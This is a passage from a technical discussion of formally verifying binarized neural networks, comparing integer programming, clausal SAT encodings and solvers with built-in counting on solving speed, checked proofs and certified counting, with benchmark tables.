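Kim and Luedtke improved the integer programs in 2025. Earlier work had solved a separate program for each wrong class, which meant nine programs for MNIST. Kim and Luedtke added variables that choose the wrong class, so only one program is needed. On a network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, this reduced the mean time from 1,421 to 359 seconds for the 20 queries they could compare.

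They also simplify the network one layer at a time before the main search. They look for neurons that no allowed change can flip and treat them as constants. Constants in one layer leave fewer free inputs for the next, where the same check may find more constants.

Next, for two neurons in the same layer, a small integer program finds the highest sum that one can reach while the other is on. If that sum is too low, the two can't both be on, and the main program gets an inequality that rules this out. Three similar inequalities cover the other combinations of on and off. The small programs are fairly easy to solve because they involve only one layer and none of the large constants that weaken the main program.

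The table gives results for 445 queries with a limit on the total change. Times and numbers of subproblems are geometric means, and each method had an hour per query:

| Method | Queries decided | Time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With the tightest inequalities for single neurons | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
| With constant neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| With constant neurons and pairs | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

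The second row adds inequalities that describe a single neuron as precisely as linear inequalities can. They didn't help, and finding them slowed the method. Propagation completeness has a similar limit, since it also concerns one neuron at a time. Pairs helped most in deep networks. For the largest network, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, the largest change that Kim and Luedtke could prove safe averaged 2.17 with the single program and 3.88 with constants and pairs.

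The benefit of finding constant neurons depends on the question. For one network, when each input pixel could change by a small amount, finding them barely changed the solving time (101 seconds instead of 99), but adding pairs reduced it to 45 seconds.

SAT solvers could use the same facts. For example, "v₁ and v₂ can't both be on" is the clause (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂). Kim and Luedtke tested these facts only with the integer programming solver Gurobi and didn't run a SAT solver either, so their study doesn't show whether the 2018 ranking still holds.

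### Proofs for solvers that count

A standard proof of unsatisfiability is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause. To check a clause, the checker usually assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

This doesn't work directly for a solver with built-in counting, because the formula contains no clauses for the neurons. MiniSatCS therefore can't produce a standard proof for its "unsatisfiable" answers. Yang and colleagues solved this by adding a new kind of proof step, which specifies a neuron and a clause that follows from it. To check (¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) in the example, the checker assumes that v is true and x₁, x₂ and x₄ are false. Only two literals can still be true, but v requires three, so the checker accepts the clause.

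CryptoMiniSat-BNN records these steps only for inferences it used to analyse a conflict, which keeps the proofs compact. The checker has been formally proved correct, down to its machine code.

Of the 960 benchmark queries, 125 are unsatisfiable. Yang and colleagues ran three solvers on them, each with its own checker and a limit of 500 seconds. The PAR-2 score is the average time in seconds, with each timeout counted as twice the limit:

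| | CaDiCaL on clauses | RoundingSat on inequalities | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| PAR-2 score, solving | 478 | 72 | 16 |
| Solved with a checked proof | 77 | 67 | 124 |
| PAR-2 score, solving and checking | 874 | 1,068 | 60 |

(The combined scores can exceed 1,000 because solving and checking each have their own limit.)

CaDiCaL is a strong modern solver, so MiniSat's age can't be the only reason clauses did badly in the earlier tests. On the queries that both solvers finished, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat. A better clause encoding might narrow the gap with CaDiCaL, but closing it would take a large speedup.

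Clauses did better than inequalities on this benchmark if every answer has to come with a checked proof. RoundingSat, which reasons with inequalities, solved nearly everything, but its checker, VeriPB, finished only 67 of the 123 proofs in time. The checker for CaDiCaL's clausal proofs finished all 77.

### Certified counting

The difference was much larger for questions about how many inputs violate a property. Yang and colleagues estimate that number with ApproxMC, which adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each constraint removes about half the remaining solutions. After m constraints, few enough solutions remain to list. If there are r of them, the estimate is r · 2ᵐ.

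A certificate for the estimate has to contain the solutions that the solver found and a proof that no others remain. With the 5,000-second limit, these were the results for all 960 queries:

| | Clauses | Built-in counting |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the count and wrote a certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Certificate also checked | 41 | 827 |
| PAR-2 score, counting | 3,778 | 1,443 |
| PAR-2 score, counting and checking | 19,256 | 3,068 |

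Auxiliary variables cause most of the difficulty. The count excludes them, but the certificate format requires a value for every variable in every solution listed. The largest architecture in the benchmark has 100 inputs and 400 hidden neurons, so a solution has roughly 500 values with built-in counting and, by the earlier estimate, about 1.2 million with sorting networks. The certificates therefore become huge and take a great deal of time and memory to check.

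When no certificate is required, built-in counting has a modest advantage over clauses. ApproxMC finished 868 of the queries with built-in counting and 770 with clauses, while a version for pseudo-Boolean constraints finished 816. Clauses are therefore a reasonable choice for an estimate that nobody needs to check.

### The bug that the checker found

Built-in counting needs new code inside the solver, and new code can be wrong. When CryptoMiniSat-BNN learns that a neuron's output is false for good, it rewrites the constraint so that it is still of the form "at least". In the example, at most two literals may then be true, so at least three of their negations must be:

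¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + ¬x₄ + x₅ ≥ 3

The solver also keeps an entry for each variable that records whether making the variable true makes the neuron's literal true or false. An early version flipped the literals but did not update these entries. If x₁ then became true, the solver counted one more true literal, although ¬x₁ had just become false, so its later inferences about the neuron could be wrong.

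According to Yang and colleagues, the mistake was hard to detect by ordinary testing. They discovered it when they ran the benchmark through the proof checker. With clauses, the solver wouldn't have needed this code at all. (The program that writes the clauses can have bugs too, and a proof checker won't notice those, because it takes the formula as given.)

### What clauses still offer

The main practical advantage of clauses is that any SAT solver accepts them. When a better solver appears, users can switch to it without waiting for someone to add counting. They also get standard proof formats and checkers that others have already tested.

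Preprocessing is also easier when every constraint is a clause. SAT solvers simplify a formula before and during the search, and each simplification technique has to work with every type of constraint. Yang and colleagues switched off two of these techniques to produce proofs. One replaces a variable in a neuron's constraint with another that always has the same value, and the other uses neurons' constraints when shortening existing clauses. CryptoMiniSat-BNN still won easily on this benchmark without them.

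Encoding the count as clauses may also allow shorter proofs, because the solver can learn clauses about partial counts. A solver with built-in counting can learn clauses only about inputs and neurons. For the two opposite neurons with 101 inputs, it would need about 4 × 10²⁹ reason clauses, since leaving out any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. The short proof with sequential counters needs only 2,601 clauses about partial counts.

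Some evidence suggests that solvers use this possibility in practice, since Reeves and colleagues attribute the effect of literal order to learning about groups of literals. But they measured that effect on MaxSAT benchmarks, not on neural networks.

The evidence from BNNs gives less support for encoding the counts as clauses. Jia and Rinard compared MiniSat with MiniSatCS on ten networks. MiniSat used sequential counters, so it could learn about partial counts, but it was still at least 25 times slower on every network. Most of these networks have low thresholds or very sparse weights, which leaves few partial counts to learn about. Running time also depends on both the number of conflicts and the time spent on each. Clauses about partial counts could have reduced the number of conflicts while the larger formula increased the time per conflict. Counting the conflicts in both solvers would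 show whether this happens.
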